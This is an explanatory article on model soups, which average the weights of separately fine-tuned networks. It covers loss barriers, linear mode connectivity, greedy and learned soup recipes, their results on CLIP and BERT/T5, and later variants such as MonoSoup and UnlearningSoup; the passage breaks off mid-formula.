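# Model soups: why averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks can give a better network

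## What a model soup is, and what a loss landscape is

A model soup is a neural network whose weights are the average of the weights of several separately trained networks, called its ingredients. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Model soups* after finding that averaging the weights of several image classifiers often produced a more accurate classifier than the best of them. Making a soup requires no further training, and the soup is the same size and runs at the same speed as any one ingredient.

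It is surprising that averaging weights ever works, because each weight works only in combination with all the others, and two networks that give nearly the same answers can have quite different weights. For many pairs of networks, the average does no better than guessing. Whether averaging does harm and whether it helps are separate questions about any soup, though they are easy to confuse.

### Weights, loss and test data

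A neural network is a function f(x, θ), where x is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and θ is a list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights and a large language model has many billions. Two networks have the same architecture if their lists are the same length and the weights at each position are used in the same place in the calculation. Averaging the weights position by position makes sense only for networks with the same architecture.

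The loss, L(θ), measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some set of examples when its weights are θ; lower is better. If every possible setting of the weights is a point on a map, the loss is the height of the ground there, and the whole surface is the loss landscape. Training moves the weights downhill, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD picks a small random batch of examples, works out which change to the weights would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights a short distance that way. The length of the step depends on a setting called the learning rate. Because the batches are random, the path is noisy, and two runs from the same point with the same settings will end in different places. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run.

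Fine-tuning is further training of a network already trained on a large general dataset. Wortsman and colleagues write it as θ_i = FineTune(θ_0, h_i), where every run i starts from the same pre-trained weights θ_0 but has its own configuration h_i, which includes the learning rate, number of steps and random seed. Their main example is CLIP, a network pre-trained on pairs of images and texts, which they fine-tune on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

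Researchers train the networks on one set of examples, choose among them using a validation set held out from training, and measure the final score on a separate test set. Test data of the same kind as the training data is called in-distribution, and a difference between the two is called distribution shift. To measure accuracy under distribution shift, Wortsman and colleagues use five further collections, including ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the objects instead of photographs. Fine-tuning can raise accuracy on in-distribution data while lowering it on shifted data, so researchers need to measure both.

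### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

With k ingredients, the plain version of a soup is

θ_S = (1/k) (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_k)

and its answer to an input x is f(x, θ_S). The older way to combine networks is the output ensemble, which runs every network on the input and averages what comes out:

(1/k) (f(x, θ_1) + f(x, θ_2) + … + f(x, θ_k))

An ensemble and a soup of the same ten networks take the same amount of computation to train. In use, the ensemble needs ten runs for every input and memory for ten sets of weights, while the soup needs one run and one set.

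If a network's output were a linear function of its weights, averaging the weights would give the same answer as averaging the outputs. Over short distances, the output is nearly linear. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, work this out for networks that all lie within a small distance Δ of their average. The outputs of two such networks differ by an amount proportional to Δ, but the soup and the ensemble differ only by an amount proportional to Δ², because the deviations from the average sum to zero and the first-order terms cancel. In their test on checkpoints from a single training run, consecutive checkpoints gave the same label to at most 87.33% of test images, whereas the averaged network and the ensemble agreed on 95.26%. The argument doesn't apply when the ingredients are far apart.

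### Why averaging weights looks as if it should fail

If a network has one weight and two training runs end at θ = −1 and θ = +1, the average of the two weights is 0.

If two training runs end at θ = −1 and θ = 1, their average is θ = 0. With the loss θ², each run has loss 1 and the average has loss 0. With the loss (θ² − 1)², each run has loss 0 and the average has loss 1. The weights are the same in both cases, so whether averaging helps depends on the shape of the loss between them.

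The function θ² is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses the standard extension to many weights, in which a function is convex if every one-dimensional slice through it is convex. On a convex landscape, a soup's loss is never higher than the average loss of its ingredients. But a neural network's loss is not convex. It has many separate low regions with high ground between them, like (θ² − 1)², which has valleys at −1 and +1 and a hill at 0.

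The second loss, (θ² − 1)², is the squared error of a toy network that multiplies its input by θ twice, when the input is 1 and the correct answer is 1. The network computes θ²x, so it returns x unchanged at both θ = −1 and θ = +1. Two runs that end at these values have found the same function with different weights, but averaging the weights gives θ = 0, and the network then returns 0 for every input. Real networks have the same problem on a much larger scale, because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, also changes the weights without changing the function.

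### The loss barrier

Whether two particular networks can be averaged safely depends on the straight line between them, and the loss barrier is the usual way to measure it. The definition in Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, is

B(θ_a, θ_b) = max over α of { L(αθ_a + (1−α)θ_b) − [αL(θ_a) + (1−α)L(θ_b)] }

where α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the loss of the network that lies a given part of the way along the line. The bracket is what the loss would be there if it simply changed at a steady rate from one end to the other. The barrier is the largest excess of the first over the second. For (θ² − 1)² the bracket is 0 everywhere and the loss reaches 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1. For θ² the loss on the line is (1 − 2α)², which never exceeds the bracket's value of 1, so the barrier is 0.

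Two networks have linear mode connectivity when their barrier is about zero (a "mode" here is a solution that training arrives at). The term comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, who measured the error rate instead of the loss. They checked 30 evenly spaced points on each line and counted a rise of under 2% as no barrier, to allow for noise. Entezari and colleagues describe networks with linear mode connectivity as lying in the same basin of the landscape. In their experiments, using the midpoint of the line instead of the maximum changed the result by less than 0.0001.

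Requiring the path to be linear is a strict condition. Earlier work had already shown that curved paths of low loss connect networks trained from different random weights. But a soup of two networks lies on the straight line between them, so a low-loss curved path does not ensure that the soup has low loss.

Definitions of the barrier differ in what they subtract. Frankle and colleagues take the highest error on the line and subtract the mean of the two endpoint errors, and Ainsworth and colleagues do the same with the loss. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, subtract the larger of the two endpoint losses. The three definitions agree when the endpoints are equally good, but otherwise the choice can decide whether a barrier exists at all. Suppose one network has loss 0.2 and the other 0.6, and the loss along the line between them could take either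 of two shapes.

| Subtracted from the loss on the line | Used by | Loss climbs evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 | Loss reaches 0.6 at the midpoint, then stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady change between the two losses | Entezari and colleagues | 0 | 0.2 |
| Plain mean of the two losses | Frankle and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Larger of the two losses | Song and Zheng | 0 | 0 |

Only the first definition distinguishes the two lines. Entezari and colleagues chose it so that a linearly changing loss would not count as a barrier. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) similarly warns that comparing with the mean can mislead when the endpoints perform very differently. Barriers from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition or the ingredients were about equally good.

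The even climb in the table also shows that a barrier of zero does not guarantee a useful soup. The soup of those two networks has loss 0.4, which is no worse than the ingredients' average but twice the loss of the better network, so it would be better to use that network alone. In this literature, "harmless" usually means no worse than the average ingredient, but a soup is only worth making if it beats the best ingredient.

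The barrier also cannot measure an improvement from averaging, because the formula gives zero at both ends of the line, so its maximum is never negative. The barrier is 0 for the one-weight loss θ², where averaging removes the entire loss, and also for a flat landscape, where averaging changes nothing. Measuring an improvement requires comparing the soup with its ingredients on test data, and the result can depend on the metric. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks trained on separate datasets, the merged network had a lower test loss than either, but not a higher accuracy.

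A recent measurement on real networks shows the same thing. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 image classifiers from different random weights, paired them, and reordered the units of one network in each pair to match the other, which is known to lower barriers in very wide networks. In networks sixteen times the standard width, a mixture of 90% of one network and 10% of its partner was more accurate than the first network alone, by 0.18 percentage points on average. The gain was consistent but tiny, and accuracy fell again towards the midpoint, where an equal soup of the two would be.

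### Averaging before model soups

Weight averaging is older than deep learning and was first studied on convex loss landscapes. The weights in an SGD run tend to jump back and forth across the lowest point, much like −1 and +1 on the curve θ². One remedy is to keep a running average of the weights without letting it affect the run. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) traces this idea to Boris Polyak, Anatoli Juditsky, David Ruppert and others. Ruppert wrote on it in 1988, and in 1992 Polyak and Juditsky proved that the average converges at the best rate any stochastic gradient method can reach. Their proof relies on convexity, so it gives no guarantee for a neural network.

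In the tutorial *Model Merging*, Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone cite a 1996 paper by Utans that averaged the weights of neural networks as a substitute for an ensemble, to keep the computation per prediction constant. By the mid-2010s it was common to average the last few checkpoints of a training run, or to keep a moving average that favours recent ones. In 2016, averaging copies of a network became the central operation of federated learning, in which many devices each train a copy on their own data.

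Stochastic weight averaging, the method of Izmailov and colleagues, is the closest forerunner of the soup. Ordinary training shrinks the learning rate towards the end so that the network settles. Their method starts from a network that has had all or most of its usual training, often about 75% of it, and then holds the learning rate fairly high, or moves it up and down in cycles, so that the weights keep wandering among good solutions. At the end of each cycle (or of each pass through the data, if the rate is constant) it adds the current weights w to a running average of the n checkpoints so far:

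w_SWA ← (n · w_SWA + w) / (n + 1)

Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer using stored means and standard deviations. The averaged network has never processed any data, so it may need one more pass over the training set after averaging to compute these statistics.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 164-layer network reached 78.49% accuracy with ordinary training and 79.77% with stochastic weight averaging over the same number of passes through the data. An output ensemble of 6 to 12 networks reached 79.84%. On ImageNet, weight averaging raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 76.15% to 76.97%. That comparison is less controlled because the averaged version had ten more passes of training.

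In one experiment, Izmailov and colleagues never lowered the learning rate. The individual checkpoints stayed at about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but averaging the weights of those from pass 140 to pass 300 gave a network that scored 81.7%. This real network matches the θ² picture, with many mediocre points scattered around a good one. The researchers attribute their method's gains to the flatness of the region where the average lies, but this explanation is still open to argument.

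Those checkpoints all came from one run, however, and each had weights close to those of the one before. Wortsman and colleagues extended averaging to separate runs that used different settings and random seeds and shared only their pre-trained starting weights.

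## How soups are made, and what they gained on image and text classifiers

Researchers usually fine-tune many copies of a network with different settings, keep the one that scores best on the validation set and delete the rest. Wortsman and colleagues trained the copies the same way but averaged their weights, and they tried three recipes for choosing which copies to include and how much each one counts.

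### Three recipes

The uniform soup is the plain average of the weights of every network in the sweep. It needs no validation data, but a few bad networks can ruin it. Most sweeps contain some, because they try settings that might not work.

The greedy soup leaves the bad ones out:

1. Score every network on the validation set and sort them from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best network.
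3. Average the next network on the list with those already in the soup, and score the result on the validation set.
4. Keep the new network if the score is at least as high as before. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list.

All the networks added to the soup are weighted equally. Trying every possible subset of 72 networks would take about 5 × 10²¹ evaluations, whereas the greedy recipe needs one new evaluation per network, so the number of evaluations grows linearly, as Song and Zheng point out. However, the greedy recipe never retries a rejected network, even if it would have combined well with one considered later.

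The greedy soup cannot do worse on the validation set than the best single network, because step 2 puts that network in first and step 4 rejects any change that lowers the score. This guarantee does not extend to the test set or to data under distribution shift. The recipe makes dozens of comparisons on the same validation images and will add a network even if the soup then classifies only one more of them correctly, so some of the soup's lead may be luck that does not carry over to the test set.

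The learned soup gives each network its own coefficient α_i and looks for the coefficients with the lowest loss on the validation set:

minimise over α and β: Σ_j ℓ( β · f(x_j, α_1θ_1 + … + α_kθ_k), y_j )

Here x_j is a validation image, y_j its correct label, ℓ the loss on one example, and β a single number that scales the outputs up or down. Wortsman and colleagues solved this by gradient descent, and got better results when they forced the coefficients to be positive and add up to 1. In one variant, each layer has its own coefficients. This recipe can give a mediocre network a small coefficient, whereas the greedy recipe must either include it or leave it out. Every step of gradient descent needs all the networks in memory at once, or 6.3 billion numbers for 72 networks of 88 million weights each. *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU* (2024) introduces a method that updates one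 block of coefficients at a time, so it can run on one graphics processor. The method also allows coefficients below 0 or above 1, and it beat the learned soup on accuracy and efficiency.

### The CLIP sweep

For their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, 72 times on ImageNet with random settings. The learning rate varied by a factor of 100, and the length of training varied from 4 to 16 passes through the data. They also varied weight decay, label smoothing and data augmentation (random crops and distortions of the training images). They held back 2% of the training images for validation.

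| | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average over five shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second best | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Learned soup, coefficients per layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Output ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Output ensemble, greedy selection | 81.90 | 49.44 |

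The greedy soup kept only 5 of the 72 networks. It beat the best single network by 0.65 percentage points on ImageNet and by almost 3 points on the shifted test sets. The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best network on ImageNet but had the highest score on shifted data. For each way of choosing members, ensembling the networks' outputs scored higher on ImageNet than averaging their weights, but took more compute to run.

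The order of the list mattered little. Wortsman and colleagues also ran the greedy recipe in three random orders, which removes the guarantee that the soup does at least as well as the best single model on held-out data. ImageNet accuracy fell to 80.79% on average, while accuracy under distribution shift rose to 51.30%.

The first two rows of the table show why the shifted gain is so much larger. Those two networks differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on shifted data, so choosing a network by its ImageNet score leaves its shifted score largely to chance. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) reports shifted accuracies from 36.71% to 50.67% across 70 of these networks. The network with the highest shifted accuracy scored only 78.11% on ImageNet. The greedy soup matched it on shifted data and was 3 points better on ImageNet,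 which no single network in the sweep did.

Wortsman and colleagues also tested small, controlled soups. Two networks that differed only in random seed scored 79.32% and 79.16%, and averaging their weights gave a network that scored 79.78%. Three networks that differed in the strength of data augmentation scored 76.42%, 78.83% and 79.08%, and their soup scored 80.24%. On shifted data, the best of the three scored 43.75% and the soup scored 47.97%. An obvious alternative is distillation, in which one new network learns to imitate the outputs of an ensemble. Distilling these three networks gave 79.79% on the original data and 45.63% on the shifted data, and took about as much training compute as the ensemble itself.

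Other groups have found similar gains with few ingredients. Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, averaged the weights of two public CLIP networks with ImageNet accuracies of 78.20% and 78.40% and got 78.97%. Mean accuracy on three shifted test sets was 41.29% and 41.86% for the two networks and 43.58% for the soup. The pre-trained network had scored 47.24% on those sets before fine-tuning, so the soup recovered only about a third of the shifted accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

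The greedy recipe does not always beat the uniform one. In *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026), both soups beat every individual CoAtNet-2 network, and the uniform soup scored higher than the greedy one. With the smaller CoAtNet-0 architecture, the two soups scored within 0.04 points of each other.

### Larger image networks

ALIGN is another network pre-trained on images and text. The greedy soup kept five of 12 fine-tuned copies and beat the best single copy by 0.5 points. The uniform soup also beat the best copy, which Wortsman and colleagues saw only when every network in the sweep was good.

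Soups also helped with ViT-G/14, a much larger network pre-trained on JFT-3B, a very large image collection. The greedy recipe kept 14 of 58 copies and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the copy with the best validation accuracy. On shifted data, the soup scored 85.02% and that copy scored 84.38%. Even choosing the best copy by its ImageNet test accuracy, which gives it an unfair advantage, yields only 90.78%. The greedy output ensemble scored about the same as the soup on ImageNet (90.93%) but lower on shifted data (84.33%).

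In 2022 the 90.94% was a record, just above the 90.88% of a network called CoAtNet-7, but another network, CoCa, reached 91.0% the same year. The size of the soup's gain is now more useful to know than its score. Since fewer than 10% of the images were still misclassified, a gain of 0.22 points removed about one error in 42. The CLIP soup removed about one in 30.

### Text classifiers

Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned language networks on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of text classification tests. The tasks ask whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether one follows from another (RTE), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). They trained 32 copies for each task, with learning rates that ranged over a factor of 1,000. These are the scores for BERT-base and T5-base, two standard language networks of the time:

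| Task | BERT-base, best single network | BERT-base, uniform soup | BERT-base, greedy soup | T5-base, best single network | T5-base, uniform soup | T5-base, greedy soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 88.3 | 76.0 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 92.4 |
| RTE | 61.0 | 52.7 | 61.7 | 78.3 | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| CoLA | 59.1 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 58.8 | 12.3 | 60.2 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

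The uniform soups often performed very poorly. On CoLA, the uniform soup of BERT-base got a correlation score of 0, which is no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that the very wide range of training settings caused the poor results.

Across five networks and four tasks, the greedy soup beat the best single network in 10 of 20 cases and tied in the other 10. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores come from the GLUE validation sets and Wortsman and colleagues describe no separate examples for choosing the ingredients. If they used the same examples to choose the ingredients and to score the soup, the greedy soup could not have lost, for the reason given above. Some of the gains are also very small. The RTE validation set has 277 examples, so BERT-base's gain of 0.7 points amounts to two more sentence pairs classified correctly.

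Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, got mixed results on held-out text with soups of Laya, a network of 421 million weights that picks one of several described options for a text. They trained it four times, changing only the random seed. The soup of all four scored 92.5%, against 92.6% for the best member, and beat the average member by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +1.3. They conclude that a soup of seeds has no downside and does not measurably help, but their results with a second training recipe are a little more favorable. With that recipe, soups of two seeds averaged 93.7%, above the best member's 93.0%, and beat the average member by 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.7.

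### Ingredients trained on different data

All of these soups combine networks trained for the same task. Wortsman and colleagues also mixed the original CLIP with six copies fine-tuned on six different image collections, including food, cars and textures, and tested the result on CIFAR-100, which none of the copies had trained on. The soup beat the original CLIP by 6.4 points, but accuracy depended heavily on which copies were included.

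Khan and colleagues compared this kind of mixing with training one network on all the data. They used four specialists, each trained on one extra kind of example, such as texts with planted misleading instructions. The average of the four kept 52% of the specialists' gains in skill over the plain network, while two networks trained on all the data together achieved 116% and 120% of those gains. At least for this network, averaging is a poor substitute for joint training if the data are still available.

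### Where soups gained little

Wortsman and colleagues found that model soups fail when learning rates are high. When they trained one of two CLIP networks at ten times the usual rate, the error rose along the line between the two networks' weights. Networks trained at such high rates usually have low accuracy as well, so the greedy recipe tries them last and rejects them. The recipe can also reject networks for reasons other than low accuracy. In the ViT-G/14 sweep, it skipped some networks trained with one version of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss landscape, because adding them caused a large drop in validation accuracy. It added networks trained with another version without this problem.

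The gain also depends on the pre-training. The greedy soup still beat the best single network after pre-training on ImageNet-22k, but by less than it had with CLIP, whose dataset is larger and more varied. The architecture and the sweep were the same in both cases.

Soups also did not improve calibration. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 CLIP networks that differed only in random seed, once as a soup and once as an output ensemble. Both were more accurate than a single network, but only the ensemble was better calibrated. Replacing an ensemble with a soup therefore makes the confidence scores less reliable.

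### What a soup costs

Most of the compute for a soup goes into training its ingredients. The 72 CLIP runs averaged about ten passes through the training data, or 720 in total. Building the greedy soup takes at most 71 further scorings on a validation set 2% the size of the training data, which is equivalent to under one and a half passes and involves no weight updates. The soup therefore adds little compute to a sweep that was going to happen anyway, but someone who runs the sweep only to make a soup must train 72 networks to gain 0.65 points on ImageNet.

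Most of the gain seems to be available with far fewer training runs. The soup of three augmentation strengths described above took three runs and reached 80.24% on ImageNet and 47.97% on shifted data. The best single network out of all 72 reached 80.38% and 47.83%. The comparison somewhat favors the small soup, because the researchers already knew which learning rates work for CLIP. In another experiment, they varied one setting at a time and averaged only the two networks trained at its extreme values. For most settings, this average beat the best single network trained at any value.

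Several recent methods try to cut the number of runs further by also using the pre-trained weights. One of them, Model Stock, averages two fine-tuned networks and then moves each layer of the average part of the way back towards the pre-trained weights. It moves a layer further when the two networks' changes to it disagree more. On the two CLIP networks that Buades and Lisani used, Model Stock reached 79.67% on ImageNet and 48.85% on shifted data, against 78.97% and 43.58% for the plain soup. Buades and Lisani's own method tries many such moves and keeps those that improve validation accuracy. Guided by ImageNet images, it did worse than Model Stock on both measures, with 79.46% and 47.49%. Model Stock's results depend heavily on the choice of pair. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues applied it to 2,409 pairs from the 2022 sweep, and a substantial fraction of the resulting networks did worse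 than the better network in their pair on both ImageNet and shifted data.

### One network instead of several

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' method, MonoSoup, uses a single fine-tuned network. It edits the change that fine-tuning made, one layer at a time. Because it doesn't average weights across runs, its result is not strictly a model soup.

Let W be the fine-tuned weights of a layer minus its pre-trained weights. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, splits W into a sum of simple patterns with sizes σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …. MonoSoup puts the k largest patterns into a strong part and everything else into a weak part. It then multiplies the two parts by different factors and adds them back to the pre-trained weights:

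λ_weak = ρ + (1 − ρ) · c  and  λ_strong = 1 − λ_weak

Here ρ = (σ_{k+1}/σ_1)², which is large when the patterns are all of similar size, and c is the size of the weak part divided by the size of W. In the simpler version, k is the smallest number of patterns that together account for 80% of the total squared size. The other version computes k from how evenly the sizes are spread, so it needs no threshold.

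If a layer has three patterns of sizes 3, 1 and 1, their squares are 9, 1 and 1, so the first pattern holds 82% of the total and forms the strong part. Then ρ is 0.11, c is 0.43, λ_weak is 0.49 and λ_strong is 0.51. The edited patterns have sizes of about 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so in this example MonoSoup simply undoes about half of the fine-tuning.

Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so every edit moves the network partly back towards its pre-trained weights. This makes MonoSoup closely related to WiSE-FT, an older method that moves all the weights back by the same fraction. The two factors can differ more in real layers than in the toy one. In an image network called ConvNeXt, the strong factor was larger by 0.35 on average, or about 0.67 against 0.33.

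The paper's results fall short of the claim in its title. Starting from the network with the best ImageNet score in the 2022 sweep, MonoSoup without a threshold scored 80.34% on ImageNet and 48.94% on shifted data, and the 80% version scored 80.03% and 49.95%. The greedy soup did better on both, with about 81.0% and 50.7%. MonoSoup beat the greedy soup on shifted data, with up to 51.60%, when it started from the network with the best shifted score. But finding that network requires the full sweep and a set of shifted test images, and its ImageNet accuracy was still only 78.29%. WiSE-FT reached 51.54% from the same network, using whichever of several fractions scored best on the shifted data.

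MonoSoup looks more useful for repairing a weak network. It raised the score of the network that did worst on shifted data from 36.71% to between 42.78% and 44.21%, and also improved its ImageNet accuracy. On three fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, it added 0.7 to 1.1 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that MonoSoup cuts computing time by a factor of 2,900 or more. For a language model with 14 billion weights, they compare 83 seconds of editing with about 240 hours for training ten ingredients. This leaves out the training of the one network that MonoSoup edits. With that included, MonoSoup needs one training run instead of ten, which cuts computing time about tenfold.

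### Weighting the ingredients by their scores

Unlearning is further training that removes particular knowledge, such as private data, from a language model while keeping the rest. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the training loss keeps falling while the network's actual quality first improves and then gets worse. A run can therefore easily continue past its best point. This makes unlearning a difficult case for soups, because the copies in a sweep differ a lot in quality.

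They score each copy by

DS = 100 · √( F² + (1 − R)² )

where F measures how readily the network reproduces the text it should have forgotten and R does the same for text it should remember. A perfect network has F = 0, R = 1 and a score of 0. Their recipe for a finished sweep, PerformanceSoup, follows the greedy steps but gives each ingredient a weight in proportion to its performance P:

w_i = P(θ_i) / Σ_j P(θ_j)

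They define P as 1 − DS. This only makes sense if DS is first divided by 100, since otherwise the worse networks would get the larger weights. Networks with scores of 40, 50 and 60 then have P equal to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so the better networks get only moderately larger weights.

Yang and colleagues compared the recipes on Qwen2.5-7B, with seven copies in the sweep and a combined quality score on which higher is better. The best single copy scored 6.014, the uniform soup 5.982, the ordinary greedy soup 6.952 and PerformanceSoup 7.108. Most of the improvement came from the greedy selection, and Yang and colleagues call the margins between the recipes not significant. The weighting made a bigger difference in one test on a smaller model, where the greedy soup scored 5.397 and PerformanceSoup 6.699. In all of these comparisons, the measure behind F and R is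 also part of the final quality score, so the recipes chose ingredients partly by the same measure used to evaluate the soups.

The gains also shrink as the unlearning method gets better. With GradDiff, a basic method, PerformanceSoup improved the quality score by 14% to 32% across six language models. With BS-T, the strongest method tested, it improved the score by 0.7% to 3.5%.

PerformanceSoup needs a finished sweep, so it saves no training. For people who have not run a sweep, Yang and colleagues offer EfficientSoup, which needs only the original model and two unlearned copies. It searches the line between the original and the better copy for the best mixture, repeatedly halving the interval, and then searches the line from that mixture to the second copy. With GradDiff on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, EfficientSoup took 1.46 hours of computing and reached a quality score of 7.187.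 Seven separate runs took 4.77 hours, and the best of them scored 6.230. Like MonoSoup, EfficientSoup gets much of its benefit by partly undoing fine-tuning that went too far. MonoSoup uses only the weights to calculate how much to undo, while EfficientSoup tests each candidate mixture, which takes more computing but can catch a bad mixture before anyone uses it.

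## Why networks with a shared starting point can be averaged

Two networks trained from different random weights usually have a high barrier between them, even when they are equally accurate. The CLIP networks that Wortsman and colleagues averaged, by contrast, had all started from the same pre-trained weights. Frankle and colleagues measured how much training two networks have to share before averaging them does no harm. They did this for five image classifiers by splitting single training runs in two.

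### The branching experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Start a network from random weights and train it for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, giving each one the images in its own random order and with its own random crops and distortions.
4. Measure the error rate along the straight line between the two finished copies.

The copies share only their random starting weights if k is 0, and they are identical if k is the last step of training, so the barrier there is zero. Frankle and colleagues tried many values in between and looked for the earliest at which the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line. Each result is an average of nine measurements.

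With k = 0, only LeNet passed. It has 266,000 weights and was trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The error along the line between its two copies rose by less than one point. For the other four networks, the error rose to the level of random guessing. The two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, each classified more than three-quarters of the test images correctly, but some mixtures of two copies of the same network did no better than picking one of the 1,000 classes at random.

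All four passed when the copies split a little later. In the table, CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Data | Split after which the barrier is gone | Share of training | Test error at the split | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
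| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | pass 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | pass 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

The number of weights does not explain these differences. ResNet-20 has 274,000 weights, almost the same as LeNet, and VGG-16 has 14.7 million but needs the shortest shared training of the four.

The table uses test error. On the training images, the barrier for ResNet-50 lasted until a later split, and the barrier for Inception-v3 was still there at the latest split Frankle and colleagues tried. Whether two networks count as connected can therefore depend on whether the researcher checks them on training or test images.

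Splitting later also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but gave the copies a full-length training run after the split, restarting the learning rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so they depend on the state of the network at the split rather than on how much training remains.

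The copies also end up well apart. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the final distance between two copies was more than half the distance one network travels during training, even when the copies split late enough to have no barrier between them. For Inception-v3 it was about half, and for ResNet-50 about a quarter. Every network on the line between the two copies still reached full test accuracy. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies that ended without a barrier generally had none at any point during training, so the two runs moved in parallel over a long distance.

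These results show that averaging does no harm after a late enough split, but not that it helps.

Frankle and colleagues also ran the experiment on pruned networks. They trained a network to the end, deleted most of its weights, starting with the smallest, reset the rest to their values at step k, and then made the two copies. The barrier disappeared earlier, at step 500 instead of 2,000 for ResNet-20, at pass 5 instead of 18 for ResNet-50, and at pass 6 instead of 28 for Inception-v3. One likely reason is that the researchers used a finished run to choose which weights to keep, so the pruned copies share more than their first k steps. When they deleted the same number of weights at random, the barrier never disappeared, except for LeNet.

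The amount of noise in training also matters. Pruned copies of ResNet-20 had no barrier between them, even when they started from the same random weights, if they trained at a tenth of the usual learning rate or if the rate rose slowly at the start. Similarly, Wortsman and colleagues found a barrier between CLIP networks when one of them trained at ten times the usual rate.

### Random weights and pre-trained weights

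Before this experiment, the only known example of linear mode connectivity came from Nagarajan and Kolter's *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained simple fully connected networks from the same random weights on non-overlapping parts of MNIST. According to Frankle and colleagues, the test error stayed constant on the straight line between the networks. In one way this is a harder test than changing the order of the images, because the two networks never saw the same image. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and LeNet's success there is weak evidence about larger problems, where shared random weights were not enough.

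Fine-tuning several copies of a pre-trained network, as in the CLIP soups, is like splitting a run in the branching experiment long after the point at which the barrier disappears. The comparison is not exact, because fine-tuning usually switches to a new dataset, whereas the data in the branching experiment stay the same after the split. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang tested fine-tuning on a new dataset in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). Two runs from the same pre-trained weights ended in the same basin, while two runs from random weights ended with a barrier between them.

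### How much sharing makes the best soup

More shared training can make two networks better to average, but the gain must shrink at some point, because averaging identical networks changes nothing. Ghyselincks, Mackenzie and Shelhamer (2026), in *When is Model Souping Tasty?*, measured both effects by making more than 5,000 soups of two networks each.

*When is Model Souping Tasty?* trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, saved a checkpoint every 10 passes through the training data, and used 26 of these checkpoints as branch points. From each branch point, it trained four copies to convergence with different optimizer settings, which gave 104 networks and 5,356 possible pairs. In 156 of these pairs, both networks have the same branch point. In the other 5,200, the two networks share the original run up to the earlier of their branch points.

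The more passes two networks shared, the more likely their soup was to succeed. But the largest gains came from pairs that had not shared too many, so a researcher who wants the best possible soup has to accept some risk that it fails. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) found something similar for pre-trained networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, ingredients gave a better soup when they moved somewhat further from the pre-trained weights, but not when they stayed very close.

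Ghyselincks and colleagues could also predict fairly well which pairs would make good soups. One useful measure was the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks give to each possible answer. For one image it is

KL(p, q) = Σ_c p_c · log(p_c / q_c)

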